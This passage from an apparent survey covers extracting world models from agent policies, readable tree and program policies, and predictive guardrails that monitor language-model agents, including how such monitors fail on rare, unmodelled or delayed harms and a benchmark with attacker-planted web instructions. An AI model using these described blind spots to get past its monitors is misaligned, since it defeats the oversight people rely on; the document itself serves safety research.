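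The robot must be able to make all ten tries, but pick-item drains its battery in a fifth of attempts, so suppose it can recharge after a loss and start again. The true probability of success is 0.7, so the number of successes in ten tries follows a binomial distribution.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | The robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
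| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The robot switches at k = 7, so the procedure returns an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. Each try adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one, so ten tries give a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.14. With a hundred tries, the estimate would be 0.695.

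A less competent robot may switch at slightly the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, it may pick the worse option if that option is at least half as likely as the better one. The robot could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimates could range from 0.55 to 0.75.

The procedure reads only the robot's first action for each goal, so nobody has to run the robot or drain its battery, even when the goals involve a drained battery. It also differs from questioning an agent to learn readable descriptions of its capabilities, because it produces numbers about the café rather than the robot.

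### What the experiments tested

Richens and Everitt recovered causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. Richens and colleagues used a larger world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. Their agents learned from a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps. The researchers then used a simplified version of the procedure to query ten agents for each walk length. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities for different maximum goal depths.

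| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of 50, more elaborate questions hardly helped, while more experience did. This makes sense because there are 100 combinations of state and action, so a walk of 10,000 steps gives about 100 observations of each, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03. The procedure seems to add very little error to what the agent had learned.

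Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The average error still shrank as agents became able to handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate in the theorem. This is encouraging, because no real agent will be competent at every goal.

However, the agents were model-based. Each one had estimated a transition function from its walk and used it to plan its answers. The procedure recovered this function from the agent's choices alone, but the researchers had designed the agents to have one. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained purely by reward ends up containing a world model, which is the case that makes the theorem interesting.

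### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent may now choose at random, and the questioner looks at which option it picks more often. This works only for δ below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. The guarantee is also weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For ten tries at an outcome with probability 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error can be up to 0.37 instead of 0.16.

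The theorem also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. Cifuentes finds this odd, but explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so in a world where every state is reachable, an agent that moves at random will eventually be in the right place and do the right thing. Only the agent's first choice, between "at most k" and "more than k", requires knowledge.

These goals still refer to the real state of the world, though. The result can fail if they refer instead to what the agent observes. For example, an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal without any information about the world. This matters in practice because developers usually train and score agents on what a sensor or program records. A robot can be excellent at keeping its gauge above 20 percent without distinguishing the gauge reading from the battery's actual charge. Cifuentes leaves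 open which facts one could recover from such an agent.

He also shows that much simpler goals, which don't require counting successes, are enough. The questioner offers a choice between r successes in a row, which has probability pʳ, and s failures in a row, which has probability (1 − p)ˢ. The error then falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the general bound from 2025.

### Irreversible harm and rare accidents

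Richens and colleagues see their result as good news for safety. Proposals such as Dalrymple and colleagues' need an accurate world model, and capable black-box agents may arrive before anyone can build such a model. If capable agents already contain one, people could extract it, and it would become more accurate as the agents became more capable. Whether this works depends on how the theorem's conditions compare with what a safety check needs.

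The condition that every state is reachable from every other excludes irreversible harm. A café with a terrace the robot can't leave doesn't meet it, nor does any world in which something can break for good. In such worlds the procedure can give the wrong probability. Suppose nobody recharges a drained battery, and the robot chooses between "at most k of the ten tries drain the battery" and "more than k do". Once the battery drains there are no further tries, so the second option is impossible for k of 1 or more. For k = 0, the robot compares the probability of ten tries without draining the battery (0.8¹⁰, about 0.11) with that of draining it on the tenth try only (0.8⁹ × 0.2, about 0.03). It always picks "at most k", so the procedure records a probability of zero instead of 0.2. The same happens for any irreversible outcome with a probability below one half.

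Cifuentes assumes reachability too, but his simpler goals suggest a way to avoid that assumption for a single fatal step. Suppose the robot chooses between two goals, "the first try drains the battery", which has probability 0.2, and "s tries in a row don't", which has probability 0.8ˢ. It prefers the second goal up to s = 7 and the first from s = 8, which places the probability of draining the battery on one try between about 0.19 and 0.20. So a policy can contain the probability of an irreversible event, though the general theorem doesn't imply that it does. This method also requires the robot to be as good at stranding itself on request as it is at staying charged.

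The procedure can miss rare accidents even in a reversible world. If an accident has a probability of 0.01 per try, having no accidents is more likely than not for up to 68 tries. The procedure therefore returns zero unless the agent is competent at goals with 69 tries, which have a depth of 139. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per try, the goals would need a depth of about 1.4 million. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has a limited horizon or sometimes fails need not have learned unlikely transitions.

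The recovered model therefore errs on the unsafe side. The procedure correctly gives impossible outcomes a probability of zero, but it also gives zero to unlikely ones. A shield built on this model would use an under-approximation of the possible outcomes, so it would miss accidents that are too rare to show up in ordinary testing.

### Which facts the model covers

The model recovered by Richens and Everitt's theorem includes only the variables that influence the agent's utility, directly or through what the agent observes. If the robot's score depends on cans delivered and charge remaining, the model need not include whether its route frightens children, unless frightening them affects deliveries.

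The 2025 theorem covers the whole transition function only because it assumes an agent that is competent at a very broad range of goals. For example, recovering the probability that a fast turn knocks over a customer requires an agent that can choose competently between "knock over at most three customers in ten turns" and "knock over more than three". There is no reason to expect a robot trained to serve cans to be good at that. If the robot was also trained to refuse harmful goals, it may treat both options alike, and its choice would then give no information about how likely the harm is.

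It is also hard to check that an agent meets the premise. One can measure how often the robot achieves a goal, but δ compares this with the best that any policy could do, and calculating that requires the transition function one is trying to find. If the robot is less competent than the questioner believes, or answers misleadingly, the procedure still returns a number for every transition, without indicating which are wrong.

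Even an agent that meets every condition of the 2025 theorem may lack important causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal without its policy revealing how two variables that change together are causally related. The transition function may show that the battery and the gauge run down in the same step, which is compatible with either one driving the other. These two possibilities lead to different outcomes when someone tampers with the gauge. Richens and colleagues therefore say that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

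### From information in the policy to a model someone can use

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in it computes a forecast. If an agent does choose its actions using an internal model that is wrong about the world, the procedure for extracting a model from its policy returns that mistaken model, as long as the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to it. This could help reveal what an agent expects, but a shield needs accurate predictions of what will really happen.

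Richens and Everitt write that one can always extract an interpretable causal model from a capable and robust enough controller. This is true only if the variables are already interpretable. Both theorems take the list of variables or states as given, and the questions have to mention them. Someone who hasn't thought of the terrace door can't ask about it. A person can read the resulting table of probabilities for six named states. The café robot's model has too many states for anyone to read the table, or ask the questions needed to fill it, without first grouping the states into rules about preconditions and effects.

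*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for similar theorems about decisions under uncertainty. The results so far answer Brooks for one class of agents. In a reversible world, any agent trained to pursue many kinds of long goals will have a policy that reflects how that world commonly behaves. Explicit models and black-box policies still differ in how an owner can correct them. A robot that consults an explicit model acts on the corrections its owner makes to that model, but correcting a table extracted from a policy doesn't change the robot's behavior unless she also retrains the robot or puts a shield in front of it.

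## Readable symbolic models against learned black-box policies

Correcting an extracted model doesn't change the robot's behaviour, so the café owner might prefer a policy that she can read and edit directly. Since 2018 researchers have built such policies by training a decision tree to imitate a neural network, and by searching for a short program that performs the task. But a readable policy doesn't predict consequences, so proving that the robot acts safely also requires a world model.

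### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Each question usually compares one number with a threshold, such as "is the battery below 30 percent?", and every path ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses decision trees as policies because their simple structure lets software check them. Trees are hard to train from reward alone, so the paper's method, VIPER, first trains a neural network and then trains a tree to imitate it.

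1. The network plays the game, and VIPER records each state and the network's action there.
2. VIPER fits a tree to the records.
3. The tree plays. It makes mistakes and reaches states that the network would have avoided, and VIPER records what the network would do in those states.
4. VIPER adds these records to the old ones and fits a new tree. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times and keeps the best tree.

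VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action costs a lot. The weight of a state is

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward if the agent takes action a and then follows the network, and V(s) is the total if it follows the network from the start. Suppose the café robot's usual action at the counter is worth 10 and rolling down the kerb is worth −90. The counter then has a weight of 100. If the options at the dock are worth 10 and 9, the dock has a weight of 1. The tree sees the counter a hundred times as often in training, so it is more likely to get the kerb right.

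VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (questions and end points) that matched the network's perfect score in the video game Pong, with the ball and paddle described by seven numbers. Imitation without VIPER's weighting needed 7,967 nodes. A tree with one question was enough to balance a pole on a cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network.

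### Writing a policy as a program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for driving policies in a small programming language. (The lead author, Abhinav Verma, is not the Verma of the café robot study.) A person first supplies a sketch that fixes the program's general shape. This one allowed a choice between several standard controllers, each of which corrects an error according to its size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. The search then fills in the conditions and numbers to make the program act like a trained neural network. As VIPER does, it repeatedly adds situations the program itself gets into to those used for comparing the program with the network.

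One of the resulting programs controls acceleration in a car-racing simulator and uses only two of the 29 available sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

The programs were slower than the network, by 13 percent on the easier training track and 45 percent on the harder one. But they steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors that mattered most to the programs went blank half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, and the network drove 21. The method also depended heavily on the sketch and on having the network to imitate. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap. Without the network, the search found a program that took twice as long on the easier track and none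 that finished the harder one.

Anyone who knows the notation can follow the acceleration program, but they can't tell from it whether the car will leave the road at the next bend, because it doesn't describe the bend or the tyres.

### What readability costs in performance

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 imitations of neural policies. The imitations were linear formulas, small neural networks, ordinary decision trees and oblique trees, which branch on a weighted sum of several inputs. On eight simple control tasks, the imitations almost always matched the original network. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, though some solved individual tasks. The type that best balanced reward and simplicity depended on the task. It was a small network for landing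 a spacecraft and a tree for Pong.

No imitation solved the Atari game *Seaquest*, whose state consists of 180 numbers. The small networks failed as well as the trees, so this result doesn't show that trees are worse than networks. The trees were limited to 128 nodes. A much larger tree might have succeeded, but it would have been much harder to read.

Decision trees no longer have to imitate a neural network. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) trains oblique trees directly and reports rewards about 2 percent higher than those of neural networks on one version of the landing task and 3 percent higher on a two-legged walker. On another version of the landing task, a tree with 32 end points did about as well as a VIPER tree with more than 1,300. But the state in that task has eight numbers, and each of the smaller tree's 31 questions can combine all of them, so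 that tree can contain 279 weights and thresholds.

Some tasks have simple solutions. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies inventory and queueing problems, where the best policy divides the states into a few regions with one action each. For queues, a simple method of learning the boundaries had an error of 0.0003, compared with 0.0038 for a neural method. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports readable policies for tasks that have a regular structure or can be described by a few well-chosen numbers, but gives much less support when the state is large.

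### Does accuracy have to suffer?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a more accurate model need not be harder to understand. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or the age of a cable. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once the data is properly prepared.

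One of Rudin's examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The researchers gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again, and their most accurate models were simple ones. Another example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. She grants that some applications may need a black box, but says she has not come across such an application in high-stakes work.

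Her evidence concerns single predictions. A wrong prediction about one manhole doesn't affect the next manhole, but a robot that takes one wrong turn may remain on the terrace for the rest of the day. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one policy differs from the best policy at only one step and earns nothing, while another matches it at only one step and earns almost the maximum. Their weights address this problem. A readable model that is 1 percent less accurate may be good enough for inspecting cables, but for an agent it also matters which decisions account for the difference.

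Many of the agents that readable policies have matched meet Rudin's condition about meaningful features, because researchers described Pong or the race track in a few named numbers. But the condition doesn't seem to be sufficient, because every compact policy failed on *Seaquest* even when Kohler and colleagues described the game by its objects instead of its pixels.

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) extends the claim to agents with a proof. For a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions, some optimal oblique tree has a depth that grows no faster than log k + 2ᵈ. Doubling the number of obstacles in a two-dimensional maze therefore adds only a constant to the bound on depth. The proof shows that the trade-off isn't universal, but it covers only mazes, and Kohler and colleagues object that such a tree isn't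 guaranteed to be readable.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. This would usually be infeasible to prove for an agent, because failing to find a readable policy doesn't show that none exists. A weaker rule, to try a readable policy first, is reasonable for managing the café robot's battery but much less promising for controlling its grip.

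Rudin also objects to using a readable model to explain a black box that still makes the decisions. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, and if it matches 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. This objection applies to a VIPER tree if the owner checks the tree but runs the network, but not if the tree replaces the network.

### Data and computing time

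A readable policy made by imitation needs at least as much data as a neural one, because it copies a neural network that must be trained first. Training a decision tree directly from reward skips the network but can work less well. On the pole-balancing task, an older method of this kind reached only 104 of 200 points after 200,000 practice runs, while VIPER, which uses imitation, reached 200.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suggest that a well-chosen programming language could reduce the data needed for learning, for example by including a ready-made test for whether an object is near, but they don't measure this. The best measured evidence of such a saving is for readable world models rather than policies. Pinductor, which has a language model write the world model, needed far fewer episodes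 than a neural world model to do about as well. Part of the saving comes from what the language model had already learned, so the comparison doesn't count all the data used.

Trees are quick to use because each decision follows a single path, which has about nine questions in a balanced tree of 769 nodes. When Kohler and colleagues rewrote their policies as plain Python programs that do one operation at a time, trees chose actions faster than networks. In practice, networks run on chips that do many operations at once, so this comparison reflects the amount of arithmetic more than how fast each policy would run on a real robot.

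Planning with a world model can take far longer than consulting a policy, which needs no search. If the café robot has three commands with three possible results each, a planner looking ten steps ahead faces 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. It can avoid most of this work by skipping states it has already examined or by calculating the answers in advance.

### Situations nobody prepared for

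People who write rules can't anticipate everything that might happen in a café, but a network trained on varied experience may cope with a spilled soup that no rule mentions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the variety of the training data limits how well a system generalises, and that only the internet offers enough variety. But a short program uses fewer inputs, so it has fewer chances to pick up accidental regularities.

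In the 2018 racing experiment, the programs finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on each. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly, so the researchers trained new networks with a reward that put less value on speed.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
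| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48; 76% finished |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54; 69% finished |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13; all finished |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46; all finished |

The percentages leave out networks that never learned their training track. Only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1, so about a third of all the networks trained on it could finish G-Track-2. Only 4 of 15 learned the second training track. Even so, the cautious networks' results refute the claim that only programs can handle the new tracks.

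In a set of grid puzzles, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only its own last action and the information that the programs used. After training on grids of at most 12 by 12, it solved four of five puzzles perfectly on grids of 100 by 100. The earlier networks, which had seen the whole grid or had a more complex design, mostly failed. The information a policy received seems to have mattered more here than whether it was a program or a network.

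When the parking space was tighter than in training, the networks' success rate at leaving it fell from 86 to 18 percent and the programs' from 26 to 16 percent. In a maze with few walls, a program written by a language model succeeded every time, while the networks succeeded about a tenth of the time. But that program used breadth-first search, which examines squares in order of distance and requires an agent that can jump between distant squares. A robot on wheels can't do that. The result also comes from a single run of the search for programs.

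Tests on familiar situations can hide differences between policies. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trains several networks on the same examples and verifies that they behave identically in the task, although they differ internally. Combinations of these networks can do better than single ones when the environment changes, which implies that the networks don't all respond to the change in the same way. A readable copy of a network can likewise match it throughout testing but behave differently in an unfamiliar situation.

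### Checking and correcting a policy

Bastani and colleagues checked how far the state in Pong can change before a policy changes its action. Each of five checks took less than 3 seconds for a decision tree policy. For a neural network, four checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was still running after an hour.

Kohler and colleagues object that such timings compare different software as well as different policies. Verification time also depends on the size of the policy. The tree with 7,967 nodes took 36 to 40 seconds per check, and in Kohler and colleagues' tests the time to verify a network rose exponentially with its complexity, so a small network can be easier to check than a huge tree. The 2018 timings still show that trees had a large practical advantage then, but they don't give a reliable ratio for current tools.

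An action that stays the same under small changes may still be the wrong action. Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove that the Pong policy never loses because they didn't have the game's transition function. So they built a simpler version with known physics, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They then used a solver to search for a starting position from which the decision tree would miss the ball.

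The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The researchers traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a poor action, and added one test at the top of the tree to correct it. The solver then proved in under 5 seconds that the repaired tree never loses in that version of the game. This is the clearest case in this literature for readable policies, because the researchers could find the fault, fix it with one change and check the whole policy again.

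The original network didn't fail from that starting position, so the tree's fault came from imitation. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't know whether the network fails elsewhere. An owner who checked only the tree would have missed any faults that only the network has.

Networks have an advantage when nobody can locate the error, because the owner can train on more examples of the right behaviour without knowing which of a million weights to change. But training can also change the robot's behaviour elsewhere, so the owner has to test it again. A person may find it just as hard to predict the effect of editing a tree with 9,757 nodes.

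### Whether people understand the result

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the rules behind a VIPER tree's action but can't work through a deep tree unaided. Following an essay by Zachary Lipton, Kohler and colleagues distinguish between being able to reproduce a single decision and grasping the policy as a whole. A large tree makes single decisions easy to reproduce but the whole policy hard to grasp, and a compact network can be easier to read in full than a very deep tree.

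Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that people can keep in mind at once. If this limit is applied literally, the pole-balancing tree, with its single question, is within it, but the 31-node tree from the simplified Pong game exceeds it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) produces trees with about 1,800 to 4,200 questions per agent and describes the most frequently used inputs as an interpretable audit trail. The distance to the nearest target appears in 18 percent of the questions. From this, a reader can learn that the distance often matters, but not what the agent will do near a target.

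There is little evidence from human readers. Kohler and colleagues measure running time and file size instead of testing readers. They cite user studies in which people found trees easier than formulas, but those studies concerned classification. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) refers to human-subject studies that consistently favour trees, citing a position paper by Alex Freitas and Lipton's essay. Abhinav Verma and colleagues call their programs readable by construction and don't test them on readers.

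The user study of capability descriptions is the most relevant measurement here. The descriptions helped people predict what an agent can do, but some readers misunderstood even short, correct ones. Before relying on a readable policy, a café owner should therefore test it by having her staff predict what the robot will do in particular situations and counting their mistakes.

### When the model contains people

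A readable world model is hardest to write where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that such a model can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that a highly accurate one would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest using sets of possible behaviours instead. Each behaviour may involve chance, but the model gives no probabilities for which of them will occur. This keeps the model readable but makes it forbid more actions.

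Suppose the café robot drives along an aisle with seated customers 50 centimetres away on either side, and it must have stopped before anyone touches it. At 0.5 metres per second it needs 0.4 seconds and 10 centimetres to stop, and at half that speed it needs 0.2 seconds and 2.5 centimetres. It must therefore keep a gap of its stopping distance plus the distance a customer can cover while it brakes.

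| What the model allows customers to do | Gap needed at full speed | Gap needed at half speed | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay seated | 10 cm | 2.5 cm | Drive at full speed |
| Move in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s | 70 cm | 32.5 cm | Drive at half speed |
| Move in any direction at up to 3 m/s | 130 cm | 62.5 cm | Drive at neither speed |

Each model is one line long, so anyone can read it. Each covers more behaviours than the one before it and forbids more actions. The first is wrong if a customer gets up. The second covers everyone who walks, including a man who jumps up for no reason, but not a running child. The third also covers the child, and it forbids using the aisle at either speed.

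A trained predictor might recognise that one customer is absorbed in her newspaper and another is putting on his coat, so the robot could pass her at full speed and wait for him. The one-line models treat the two customers alike because they don't represent coats or newspapers. But if the predictor is wrong that the woman is absorbed, the robot may hit her, whereas the second one-line model protects her as long as she moves no faster than it assumes she can.

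The owner can recover some of the lost speed with a more detailed set. If she can show that a seated customer needs at least one second to leave a chair, and if the robot notices at once when someone starts to rise, it has time to stop from full speed. Each detail that lets the robot do more is also a claim that could be wrong, so she has to justify the one-second minimum for every customer, including a child who slides off sideways.

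### Letting the black box propose and the model check

The owner can use both a capable network and a readable model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an unreadable AI system can still have a safety guarantee if a verifier can show that the system or its output meets the specification in the world model. The café robot's network can choose routes and grips, while a small explicit model checks each proposed movement. A shield is one version of this arrangement.

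| | Cost this removes | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Nobody has to fit the whole policy into a small tree | The check blocks some harmless actions |
| Data | The model can leave out skills such as gripping | Someone needs evidence about every dangerous outcome |
| Computing time | The model doesn't have to search for a good plan | The robot needs a check before each movement |
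| Unforeseen situations | The network can respond to things the model doesn't mention | The check can't detect dangers that the model leaves out |
| Verification | Nobody has to analyse the network's weights | Someone has to verify the model, the checking software and the sensors |
| Correction | A new prohibition takes effect without retraining | The network may keep proposing forbidden actions |
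| Understanding | The staff don't have to follow the network's workings | They have to understand the model and the rule |

The check can still reduce performance substantially. If the aisle is 10 metres long, driving at half speed adds 20 seconds to each trip. With thirty trips an hour, the robot loses ten minutes of every hour, even if its network would never have hit anyone. Retraining the network with the check in place may recover some of this time, because the robot can learn to use another route when the aisle is full. But training for speed also rewards any risky movement that the model wrongly permits.

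The check also needs the distance to the nearest customer, but a camera supplies only pixels. Bastani and colleagues assumed that the state is given as named numbers, and considered this reasonable for safety-critical systems because most verification needs such a state anyway. In the café, a second neural network would probably have to find the customers in the image. If it misses a child behind a chair, the explicit model receives a distance of two metres and lets the robot drive on, which would be safe only if that distance were correct.

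## Predicted consequences as a check on language-model agents

A language-model agent that works through a browser or a desktop is even harder to describe in named facts than the café robot. Its state is whatever is on the screen and in the files behind it, and nobody has a complete list of facts describing it. Developers have therefore built checks, which they call predictive guardrails, in which a trained model forecasts the consequences of a proposed action.

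### From a proposed action to a verdict

Suppose the café owner asks a language-model agent on her office computer to free some disk space, and the agent proposes deleting the till's old log files. A reactive guardrail, which checks only the action and the current screen, would probably allow this because deleting logs is a normal way to free space. A predictive guardrail would first predict the consequences of deleting them.

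1. It holds the action back and collects the current state of the screen, the task, the agent's recent steps and the owner's written policies.
2. A predictor forecasts the consequences. The files will disappear at once, and next spring the accountant will be unable to check the year's takings.
3. The guardrail compares the forecast with the policies. One policy requires the café to keep its sales records for six years, and the forecast breaks it.
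4. The guardrail blocks the action and returns the reason, perhaps with a suggestion to copy the logs to a backup disk first. The agent then proposes another action, which goes through the same check. If the forecast had broken no policy, the original action would have gone ahead.

A predictive guardrail usually judges an action by a single forecast or score, so an action that passes may still have unsafe outcomes that the predictor didn't consider. A shield also blocks actions, but it uses a list of every outcome that can follow each action.

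### A language model as the predictor

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single prompt to have one language model make the forecast, compare it with the policies and write the advice. Its main example of delayed harm is an agent that changes a computer's Python version to get one project running. The project then works, but other services that depend on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system.

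The predictor writes two forecasts in ordinary language. One describes the change on the screen, and the other describes the effect on the whole task, such as whether the action creates an irreversible obstacle. Chen and colleagues ask for the longer forecast directly because they consider simulating one screen after another unreliable when pages change or attackers interfere. The predictor also lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives the reasons, revises its overall plan and tries again.

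In the main tests, GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen3-Max the predictor. On 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies from 87 to 99 percent, and the share it completed from 22 to 35 percent. On WASP, where web pages contain instructions planted by an attacker, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent and completion from 63.1 to 97.6 percent. With HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, the agent reached 93 percent compliance on both benchmarks but completed fewer tasks. SafePred increased average token use per OS-Harm task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled the time.

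The evidence is weaker for delayed harm, which is the main reason to predict consequences. Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. GPT-4o followed the policies in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety prompt instead, it also followed them in all 44 but completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on the 44 tasks as 35 percent, but this appears to be the figure for all 100 tasks. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

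Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller predictor on about 1,500 forecasts by larger models. It reached 94 percent compliance on OS-Harm, with 23 percent of tasks completed. The training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, so these results don't show how well the predictor would do on unfamiliar tasks.

### A compact learned predictor

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with arrays of numbers. A language model converts each observation and proposed action into 2,560 numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and updates it at every step, predicts what the summary would be after the action. DreamGuard uses this prediction to compute one score for immediate harm and one for risk that has built up over several steps. Risk can build up when, for example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a working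 folder and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file.

Lin and colleagues also train the second score on the steps before the harm so that warnings come early. The target is 1 one step before the harm, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. They use safe runs to set the alarm thresholds, much as SafeCommit uses past cases to set its cutoff.

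DreamGuard was trained on one benchmark, SafetyDrift. On runs held back from training, it raised an alarm in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs and 3.7 percent of safe ones. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe runs, so the test was small. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74 to 77 percent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10 to 29 percent of safe ones. Its early warnings on SafetyDrift came an average of 3.6 steps before the harm, although the training labels mark only the last three steps as risky. The network may have learned to recognise the kinds of task that end badly, which would help less on new kinds of task.

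Lin and colleagues also attached the guardrails to a working agent, GPT-5.1, and gave it 48 dangerous cases and 52 harmless ones.

| Guardrail | Dangerous cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard (reactive) | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard clearly helped, but it beat the best reactive guardrail by only three cases. Its big advantage is speed: a check took about 0.025 seconds on average, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same researchers' tests on recorded runs. But DreamGuard doesn't give reasons or suggest a safer action.

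SafePred did far worse in Lin and colleagues' test than in its own paper. The two evaluations used different tasks, agents and measures, and Lin and colleagues had to adapt SafePred, a competitor to their own system, to their test. Anyone choosing a guardrail should therefore test it with their own agent and tasks.

### A Markov chain of recorded runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system first released as Pro2Guard, use a model that people can read. A designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household agent these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than ten minutes. Each possible combination is a state. A program counts how often the agent's recorded runs go from state i to state j and estimates the probability of that move as

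P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of next states that the designer considers possible. The added 1 gives each possible move a nonzero probability, even if it was never recorded. With 30 recorded moves out of i and three possible next states, a move that was never recorded still gets a probability of 1/33.

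The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The model checker PRISM computes the probability that the chain never reaches an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In one example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the probability of staying safe is 0.86. This is below the threshold of θ = 0.9, so the monitor sends a warning that names the rule and the risky step.

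The chain does not include actions. It describes how this particular agent usually continues from a given state, so it can distinguish between two proposed actions only if they lead to different states. A new version of the agent also needs new recordings.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks from SafeAgentBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
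|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved much more of the agent's work than stopping it did. Each check took less than 0.05 seconds because the program had calculated the probabilities for every state in advance.

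The researchers also applied the method to a driving simulator. The monitor gave its longest warning, 38.7 seconds before a collision, at a threshold of θ = 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before a collision.

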